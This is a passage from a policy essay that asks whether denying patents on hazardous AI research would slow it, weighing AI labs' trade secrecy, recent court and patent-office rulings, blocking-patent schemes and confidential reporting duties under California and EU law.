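
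The Senate confirmed John Squires as director of the patent office on 18 September 2025, and eight days later he issued a review panel's decision withdrawing that rejection. The panel agreed that Google's claims involved mathematics, but found that they improved how the model worked and reduced the storage it needed. In December, Kim (2025), a deputy commissioner at the office, added the decision to the manual that patent examiners follow in *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*, and described this as consistent with existing practice. Ritti (2025), in *US Supreme Court won't review Recentive, as USPTO formalizes Desjardins*, called the rules "newly-loosened".

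Courts can still invalidate patents that the patent office grants. Three days after Kim's memo, the Supreme Court declined to review *Recentive*, so the ruling stands. In November 2026, the Court declined to hear two more challenges to the Federal Circuit's approach to computer-related inventions (Brachmann, 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis*).

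Companies' secrecy probably has less to do with legal uncertainty than with the difficulty of seeing a training method from outside. *Recentive* makes new uses of AI harder to patent than improved training methods, so if legal uncertainty were the main reason for secrecy, companies should be patenting the training methods and keeping the new uses secret. OpenAI does roughly the opposite. The patent office's change could still have an effect, but most patent applications it encouraged would not be public yet.

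### What companies still publish

Google's main AI laboratory, DeepMind, has become more careful about publishing. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* interviewed seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting of papers. DeepMind now waits six months before releasing "strategic" papers on generative AI, and researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises the *Financial Times* report, and Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes from it.

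One researcher could not imagine the company releasing "the transformer papers" today. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. Two months before the *Financial Times* report, Google (2025) said it remained committed to sharing what it learned with the wider field. A six-month delay is compatible with that promise but gives Google a head start.

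Conference papers show a smaller change. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry funded less than 2% of AI papers in 2015 and more than 11% in 2020. The share then fell by 14%, to roughly 9.5%. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of experimental papers with an industry author at five AI conferences had fallen since peaking between 2018 and 2021. These shares may have fallen because the number of academic papers grew faster. Neither study shows whether any papers that companies withheld would have been important, and a company could publish as many papers as before while withholding the few that rivals most wanted to read.

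AI companies leave much out of the documents they publish about their models. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) checked whether 13 companies disclosed 100 kinds of information, such as where the training data came from and how much computing power the training used. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5.

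Part of the fall comes from Wan and colleagues rewriting the criteria for 2025 and adding companies such as xAI, which scored only 14. But some companies also stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power behind its main model in 2024 but not in 2025, although it was still one of the most open companies in the index.

Training data and computing power were among the subjects companies revealed least about, even when they let anyone download their models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta all release model weights but averaged only 30 points. Someone who downloads a DeepSeek model can run and modify it without knowing exactly what went into it.

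Trade secrets also affect what the public learns about safety. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what outside safety evaluators could publish. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), the companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices might carry secrets to rivals. One proposal was to stop evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

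Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it removed secret details but did not seek to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts. Evaluators need to see confidential information to judge whether a model is safe, so some conflict over what they can publish is hard to avoid.

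### How well the secrets hold

Employees can take trade secrets with them when they leave. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. By Wright's count, companies filed more than 1,200 trade secret cases of all kinds in American courts in one recent year. But a company has to notice a theft before it can sue, and copying a training method leaves much less evidence than copying files.

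Researchers who change employers can legally use most of what they take with them. Trade secret law does not stop them from using their general skill and experience, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not enforce non-compete agreements. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Google DeepMind was struggling to keep its top researchers. When one of them leaves, the new employer gains a good sense of which ideas are worth trying, even if the researcher never reveals a secret.

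Competitors have also been catching up quickly. The best downloadable models are Chinese, and they trail the leading American models by some months. Foley & Lardner's *Global AI Patent Surge* (2026), a law firm's summary of WIPO's findings, credits DeepSeek with showing that a competitive reasoning model can cost far less than assumed. A rival that matches a new model within a year does so before a patent application filed on the day of the discovery would normally become public.

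A rival can catch up with an AI company without access to its secrets. It might find the same method independently, work from published papers or invent something different that works just as well. It might also train its own model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. The time it takes to match a model's performance is therefore only a rough guide to how long the method behind it stays secret. A technique might remain unknown for years after it stops giving its owner an advantage.

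The separate cryptographic discoveries by Anthropic and OpenAI also suggest that independent discovery is common among the leading AI companies. Trade secret law gives no protection against it.

### What outsiders cannot count

A company with no patent on a training method may be keeping the method secret, but it may also have published it or filed an application that the patent office has not yet made public. OpenAI, for example, published its early research on how models improve with size and on training them with human feedback, and PatentVest notes that nobody can now patent those ideas.

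Unpublished research is even harder to measure. Calvin and Leung left trade secrets out of their analysis because information about them was so hard to obtain. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) warns that without internal records it is very difficult to know when a company publishes only favourable findings. A laboratory that publishes 10 of the 50 useful discoveries it makes in a year looks the same from outside as one that makes 10 and publishes them all.

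The research that companies keep secret may include the most dangerous work. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources, concerns that some of the companies' unreleased models might be too powerful ever to release. The same month, Google DeepMind researchers asked for freedom to discuss AI risks publicly despite their confidentiality agreements, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Outsiders learn of such work mainly from employees and cannot estimate how much more there is.

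These observations also cannot show what AI companies would have done if patents had protected training methods well. Every leading developer faced the same uncertain law, and most turned to secrecy while the commercial value of their research was rising sharply. Either the uncertain law or the rising value could have made them more secretive, and there are no AI companies with reliable patents on training methods to compare them with.

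## What a patent bar would change in hazardous AI research

A patent bar would take little from the leading AI companies, which keep their most valuable training methods secret and seldom patent them. Other developers depend more on patents, and some opponents of AI hope to use patents to obstruct it.

### What the bar would cover

If Congress copied the nuclear rule, it would deny patents only on inventions useful solely for a dangerous purpose. Few AI inventions would fall under that rule. A method for training a model to design pathogens could often train one to design vaccines too, so its inventor could still patent it. A rule against patents on anything that makes AI models much more capable would cover the important research and a great deal of ordinary software.

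European law leaves more to the judgement of examiners, who can refuse a patent if commercial use of the invention would offend public order or morality. *Morality*, a California Law Review note that favours a similar review in the United States, describes how the European Patent Office weighed the medical benefit of a mouse engineered to develop cancer against the animals' suffering. The office allowed claims on mice but not on rodents in general, because nobody had shown that other rodents would be as useful.

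An examiner could weigh an AI training method the same way, but would have to predict how people would use it. The law professor Robert Merges, whom the note cites as an opponent of such reviews, thinks nobody can reliably make that kind of prediction.

### Testing the argument for a bar

For a bar to reduce hazardous AI research at an acceptable cost, four things would have to be true:

- Patents provide a substantial part of the incentive to do the research.
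- The research would not pay if the developer had to keep it secret.
- Developers would not move it abroad.
- The public would lose less from unpublished inventions than it gained from the research that stopped.

The legal scholar Enrico Bonadio argues that very few companies would invest in a field without the prospect of patent royalties. That is plausible in biotechnology, which he was writing about. For AI, the most direct evidence is which patents companies file, and PatentVest found no OpenAI patent on the main stage of training its language models. Companies that lost software patents after *Alice* did not cut their research budgets either.

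Share prices give Bonadio's view some support. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) found that the stock market values AI patents more highly than other patents in both countries. But investors may be valuing the technology, which the company would still have without the patent.

A patent bar can't stop more projects than developers would otherwise have patented. Suppose developers would patent 5 of 100 hazardous AI projects and keep the other 95 secret. Even if the bar led them to drop all 5, the number of projects would fall by only 5%.

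Whether secret research pays depends mainly on how much outsiders can see. In Ganglmair and Reimers's model, suppose a training method has a visibility of 0.1 and would be worth $1 billion to a company that had it to itself. If trade secret law is as strong as in the earlier examples (0.8), the method is worth $100 million with a patent and $720 million as a secret. The company would choose secrecy even if it could patent the method, and would go ahead if the research cost less than $720 million. These numbers are invented, but the leading companies have spent heavily on training methods that they did not patent.

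The claim that work would not move abroad is probably true, but it adds little support to the argument. Feeney, Cockbain and Sterckx, in *Ethics, Patents and Genome Editing*, warn that uneven rules encourage companies to take gene editing to countries without restrictions. Those rules restrict the work itself, whereas a patent bar would apply wherever a company put its laboratory.

A bar might instead push developers towards safer methods. In *Brüstle v. Greenpeace*, the EU's highest court ruled out patents on inventions that require destroying human embryos. Bonadio argues that this encourages drug companies to use stem cells from other sources. An equivalent rule for AI would deny patents on dangerous training methods but still grant them on safer ones. It would have little influence on a company that patents neither.

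The value of lost publication is the hardest to judge. If developers dropped 2 of the 5 projects they would have patented and hid the other 3, total harm would change by −2 + 5(b − m), where b is the benefit of publication to defenders and m is the help it gives to imitators. Harm would rise by half a unit if b were 0.6 and m were 0.1, but fall by 3 units if b were 0.3 and m were 0.5. Either change is small compared with total harm of about 100 units, and would be proportionally smaller if the secret projects are also the most dangerous, as Anton and Yao's model would suggest.

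### How different developers would respond

| Developer | Most likely result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier company with secret training methods | No change | High |
| Start-up that needs patents to raise money | Displacement into patentable products | Low |
| Chip designer | Suppression of some designs, if the bar covers chips | Low |
| University | Research and publication continue without patents | Moderate |
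| Foreign developer | No change | High |

A frontier company would lose a few patents on narrower training methods, such as OpenAI's use of videos to teach a model to operate a computer. It would probably keep similar inventions secret in future, so the bar would cause a small amount of concealment.

The evidence conflicts on whether patents help start-ups raise money. The economist Joan Farre-Mensa and colleagues found that approval of a first patent raised a start-up's probability of getting venture capital by 59%, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Using IP to Drive Business Value* (2025). Information technology companies were among those that benefited most. But Helmers and Love found that software start-ups heavily exposed to *Alice* had no more trouble raising money than others.

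Both findings could be correct if investors use patents to choose among companies. Suppose a fund can back 10 of 50 AI start-ups and prefers those with patents. If none of the 50 can get one, the fund will choose a different 10 but may invest just as much. Total investment would fall only if investors needed patents to stop larger companies from copying the product. A founder who expected such copying could switch to one of the many products outside the bar where AI skills are useful.

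Chip designers have more reason to want patents, because their products are easy to examine and expensive to develop. A bar could make some designs unprofitable. But the same chip can train a dangerous model or a harmless one, so a bar limited to dangerous uses would hardly affect chips, while one broad enough to cover them would affect the whole computing industry. Designers could also keep some manufacturing methods and software secret, so it is very uncertain how much a bar would suppress chip development.

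University researchers would still want to publish, but their employers could lose income. *Morality* reports that patents on an early gene-splicing method earned Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, more than $200 million. Without patents, a university might put less effort into turning a discovery into a product. It would also lose the power to attach safety conditions to a licence, and the method would still appear in a journal.

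A foreign developer would lose only its American patents. *AI Patents in the United States and China* reports that private firms, universities and state-owned enterprises all hold Chinese AI patents, while a small group of large private companies holds much of the American total. Universities and state enterprises probably have less reason to care about American royalties.

An American bar could still affect Chinese research indirectly. The same study found that Chinese AI patents rely heavily on leading American technologies, so hiding American inventions might slow later work in China. But Chinese researchers can also learn from papers and published software, which a patent bar would not restrict.

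### How a bar could help the largest developers

Thomas Magnani, another opponent of using patent law to control biotechnology, argued that denying patents could increase the use of a controversial invention, because without a patent holder to stop them, "everyone would be free to make and use" it. Bonadio replied that far fewer companies would invest in the invention. Magnani's argument looks stronger for AI, because companies have invested without patents on their main methods.

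Suppose a small company patents a way to train models with half the usual computing power. A large developer would have to buy a licence, buy the company or find another method. Under a bar, the large developer could copy the method if it learned the details, and a dangerous technique would then be available to a company with the computers to use it on a much larger scale. The small company might prevent this by keeping the method secret, but the method would then be harder to sell, because a buyer would want to see it first.

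Patents can also threaten large developers. A comment on *How to troll for good*, a forum post about AI and intellectual property, points to a Forbes article on whether Google could sue OpenAI for using the transformer. A bar that cancelled existing patents, as the one Congress placed on nuclear patents in 1946 did, would remove this risk immediately. A bar on new applications would leave existing patents in force for up to 20 years.

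A patent bar would probably speed up hazardous AI research modestly overall. Large technology companies often license their patents to one another, so many of those patents already do little to slow their research. *Alice* reduced lawsuits against large companies, but Acikalin and colleagues found no clear rise in those companies' research. A bar would most help rich developers with few patents to trade, which describes OpenAI and Anthropic better than Google.

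### What refusing a patent might signal

Some scholars value refusing a patent for the message it sends the public. Holbrook (2006) argues in *The Expressive Impact of Patents* that granting a patent gives a controversial technology the government's approval. *Morality* reports a practical concern from the law professor Sivaramjani Thambisetty that legislators may be reluctant to restrict an invention once somebody owns a patent on it. On this view, a patent bar could make later regulation easier even if it stopped no research by itself.

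In a 2018 article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies technology policy, proposed that governments use their patent systems to regulate gene editing, and cited the atomic bomb as a precedent. Feeney and colleagues explain that an advisory committee would help the government decide when to exert control over a patent. They see this as more legitimate than leaving the decision to patent holders, but worry that work on patents could distract governments from passing stronger laws.

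A government could announce a patent bar on hazardous AI research, appear to have acted, and leave every laboratory free to continue. Nobody has measured whether such a symbolic refusal makes investors or scientists more cautious. The bar on nuclear weapon patents is a poor test, because Congress also threatened to imprison people who revealed weapon designs.

People who want to stop dangerous AI research usually ask for much more than a patent bar. *Why a research ban that seems extreme*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes making it illegal to publish new AI algorithms. It estimates that such a law would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations, though this is a guess. American courts presume that government orders blocking publication in advance are unconstitutional, so a publication ban would face a difficult legal challenge. A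 patent bar leaves everyone free to publish, so it avoids that problem but also restrains very little.

### Patenting a technology to block it

Some opponents of a technology have instead tried to patent it themselves and refuse to let anyone use it. In December 1997 the biologist Stuart Newman applied for a patent on creatures made by mixing human and animal embryo cells. He had never made one and did not intend to. Weiss (1998) reported in *Rifkin Files Human-Chimp Chimaera Patent* that Newman and the activist Jeremy Rifkin, who co-owned the application, wanted to stop anyone from using the technique and to force a debate about patents on living things.

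When scientists later discussed making human–mouse embryos, Rifkin warned that they would be liable for infringement if the patent office granted the application. In *Chimera conflict*, Kamenetsky quotes him as saying, "we determine who will be able to exploit this technology for 20 years."

The patent office never granted Newman's patent. Newman told PBS's *Extended Interview* that examiners had called the idea unoriginal, since scientists had already mixed goat and sheep embryos, and had found his description too vague. Their main objection was that some of the creatures would be too human for anyone to own. By 2005 one version of the claims excluded other primates, and the office rejected that too, according to Patently-O's *USPTO* (2005). Newman still considered the effort a success because it attracted press coverage and, by his estimate, about 50 law review articles.

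Patent holders have had more success with conditions on licences. In 2016 the Broad Institute, a research centre, licensed its gene-editing patents to the agricultural company Monsanto on the condition that the company not develop gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who helped invent gene drives, planned to use patents to make other scientists disclose their experiments in advance. MIT Technology Review's *Stop “Gene Spills” Before They Happen* (2016) quotes the law professor Jacob Sherkow, who thought the plan was legally possible but might require Esvelt to sue people.

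*Patent Trolling to Save the World*, a forum post whose author claims no expertise in patent law, proposes that an inventor, or a charity that buys inventions, patent techniques that make AI more dangerous and sue anyone who uses them. Its example is Flash Attention, a method that makes transformers run faster. If nobody could use such methods commercially, AI would be less profitable and might attract fewer researchers.

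The plan has several weaknesses:

| Limit | Why it matters for AI |
|---|---|
| Secret infringement | The patent holder can't sue over a training method it never sees |
| Earlier work | A published idea is no longer new, and AI researchers have published a great deal |
| Workarounds | A company can often change a method enough to avoid the patent |
| Research use | Patent holders by tradition don't sue academic scientists |
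| Government use | The US government may use any patented invention if it pays compensation |
| Territory | An American patent does not restrict work done in China |
| Cost | One commenter thought a patent holder might need hundreds of millions of dollars for lawsuits |

Secret infringement is probably the most serious of these. A software patent holder commenting on *Could patent trolling delay AI timelines* pointed out that the methods most relevant to safety are usually the hardest to detect in use. Product applications are easier to detect, but blocking a chatbot feature would do little to prevent dangerous research.

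Even a patent holder who detects infringement and wins in court may not be able to stop the work. Scheinerman and Sherkow (2021), in *Governance Choices of Genome Editing Patents*, note that courts can either award money, typically a royalty, or order the infringer to stop. A rich AI company could treat a royalty as another research expense.

The application would also publish the method, including to people in countries where the patent has no force. Another commenter on the original post warned that the threat of lawsuits could lead AI companies to patent inventions they now keep secret, to have patents of their own to trade. The post's author found the argument about corporate secrecy convincing and gave up on the idea as a way to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe.

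Blocking patents are more promising where outsiders can see the invention in use, as with chips or released organisms. Sherkow has suggested that patents could restrain unethical gene editing in countries with strong patent law but weak regulation, according to the Carl R. Woese Institute for Genomic Biology. Scheinerman and Sherkow worry that this gives private owners power over public decisions, and that an owner could suddenly lift its restrictions. A patent bar would remove the option of blocking patents, because opponents and cautious universities could no longer obtain patents either.

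In *Science* in 2023, Cason Schmit, Meg Doerr and Jennifer Wagner proposed a related plan that uses licences on software and data. Undark's *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights* (2023) summarises it. Developers would release their work on condition that users follow ethical rules and pass the same conditions on to anyone who builds on it. A quasi-governmental body, acting as what the three call a "troll for good", would enforce the licences and could fine offenders.

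A company that developed everything itself would never have to accept such a licence. A commenter on *How to troll for good* feared that enforcement would destroy start-ups while the largest companies survived. Courts have barely tested existing AI licences with ethical conditions. One expert interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) said these licences could create a "false sense of security", and another said that copyright may not cover some parts of an AI system.

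### Changing trade secret law

If secrecy makes hazardous research profitable, a government could try to weaken the legal protection of secrets. In the earlier example, halving the strength of trade secret law would cut the value of the secret training method from $720 million to $360 million. That could stop a $500 million project that a patent bar would not have affected.

But the weaker law could also spread the danger. A researcher could take the method to a rival with less fear of a lawsuit, and the rival could use it openly. The original developer might respond by letting fewer employees see the method, which would make safety problems harder to notice inside the company.

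Courts may unintentionally weaken trade secret protection. The law does not protect information that others can readily work out. Sprankling, in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, expects courts to start judging this by what an AI system, rather than a person, could work out. Some customer lists would then lose protection because an AI system could rebuild them quickly. A training method that depended on years of private experiments would be safer, at least until AI systems could repeat the experiments cheaply.

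Sprankling also describes a new kind of extortion, in which someone who legally works out a company's secret could threaten to publish it unless the company pays. American states differ on whether this is a crime, and Sprankling wants Congress and the states to penalise it. Publishing a dangerous AI method could harm the public as well as the company. A patent bar might make such threats slightly more tempting, because the person who worked out the method could not earn money by patenting it.

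Federal law already protects people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to officials in order to report a suspected violation of the law. An employee who believes that a legal AI project is dangerous can't rely on this protection. Sprankling's main safety proposal would extend it to anyone who confidentially tells a designated official about an AI secret that they have reason to believe poses a significant risk to public health or safety.

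This would not reveal the company's secret to competitors. It would probably not make research much less profitable, so it would suppress dangerous work only if officials had the power to act on what they learned. It also depends on an employee recognising the danger and being willing to report it.

### Confidential reports to regulators

Patents can alert regulators to a danger. Sprankling gives the example of Ananda Chakrabarty's application to patent an engineered bacterium, which led to a public dispute over the risks of genetic research. The Environmental Protection Agency later adopted rules for such organisms. If a company keeps an AI method secret, regulators have to learn of its dangers in another way.

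Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that a government can require companies to reveal different information to different audiences, or to reveal it in stages. They mainly discuss systems that make decisions about people, such as software that screens job applicants, but the approach also suits hazardous research. A regulator could receive the full method and organisations at risk could receive a warning, while competitors receive nothing.

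California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, already requires some confidential reporting. The largest developers must send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law exempts these reports from public records requests.

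The same Act protects employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, even when the company has broken no law. This covers some of what Sprankling proposed, but not for every employee or in every state.

The EU's AI Act requires more technical detail. Since August 2025, companies that put general-purpose models on the European market have had to document how they trained the models and give the records to the EU's AI Office on request. For the most powerful models, they must also notify the European Commission and report serious incidents. Officials must protect trade secrets they receive. These duties may not apply to a dangerous model that a company never puts on the market, whereas California's risk summaries cover internal use.

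Neither law requires a developer to report each hazardous discovery, as US law does for certain nuclear inventions. A California company could describe a risk in general terms without explaining the method behind it. EU officials can obtain more of the method, but only if they know that a model exists and ask for the records.

Confidential reporting keeps instructions from imitators, but it also keeps information from outside researchers who might find a remedy. Regulators could reduce that loss by warning the people who need to prepare, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their cryptographic discoveries after telling the US government. Regulators would need enough technical staff to understand the reports and enough security to protect them, since a collection of dangerous AI methods would be an obvious target for thieves.

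Officials also need authority to intervene. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model on the market. California's emergency services office can receive a report of a dangerous internal project, but the Act gives it no power to stop the research.
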